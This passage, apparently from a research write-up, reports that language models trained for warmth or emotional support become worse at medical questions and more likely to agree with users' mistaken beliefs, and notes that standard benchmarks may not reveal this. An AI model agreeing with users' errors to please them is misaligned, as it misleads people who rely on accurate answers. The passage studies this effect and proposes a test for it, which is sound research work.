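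Their results show a gap in the covariance rule. For an ideal policy, replies to a message depend only on the rewards for replies to that message, so training with a judge that never scored medical answers could not change them. Real models use the same weights for every message, so training on some messages can change replies to others. These models were trained on a general mixture of conversations and became worse at medical questions. A companion trained only on emotional support could also become worse at them, even if its judge never rewarded a false statement.

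Standard tests might not reveal that a model has become more likely to agree with users' mistakes. Four of the five warm models kept their scores on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as before. RLVER also relied on similar tests. A more direct test would ask the model the same factual questions before and after training, with and without a sad remark and a mistaken belief, and count how often it agrees with the mistake.
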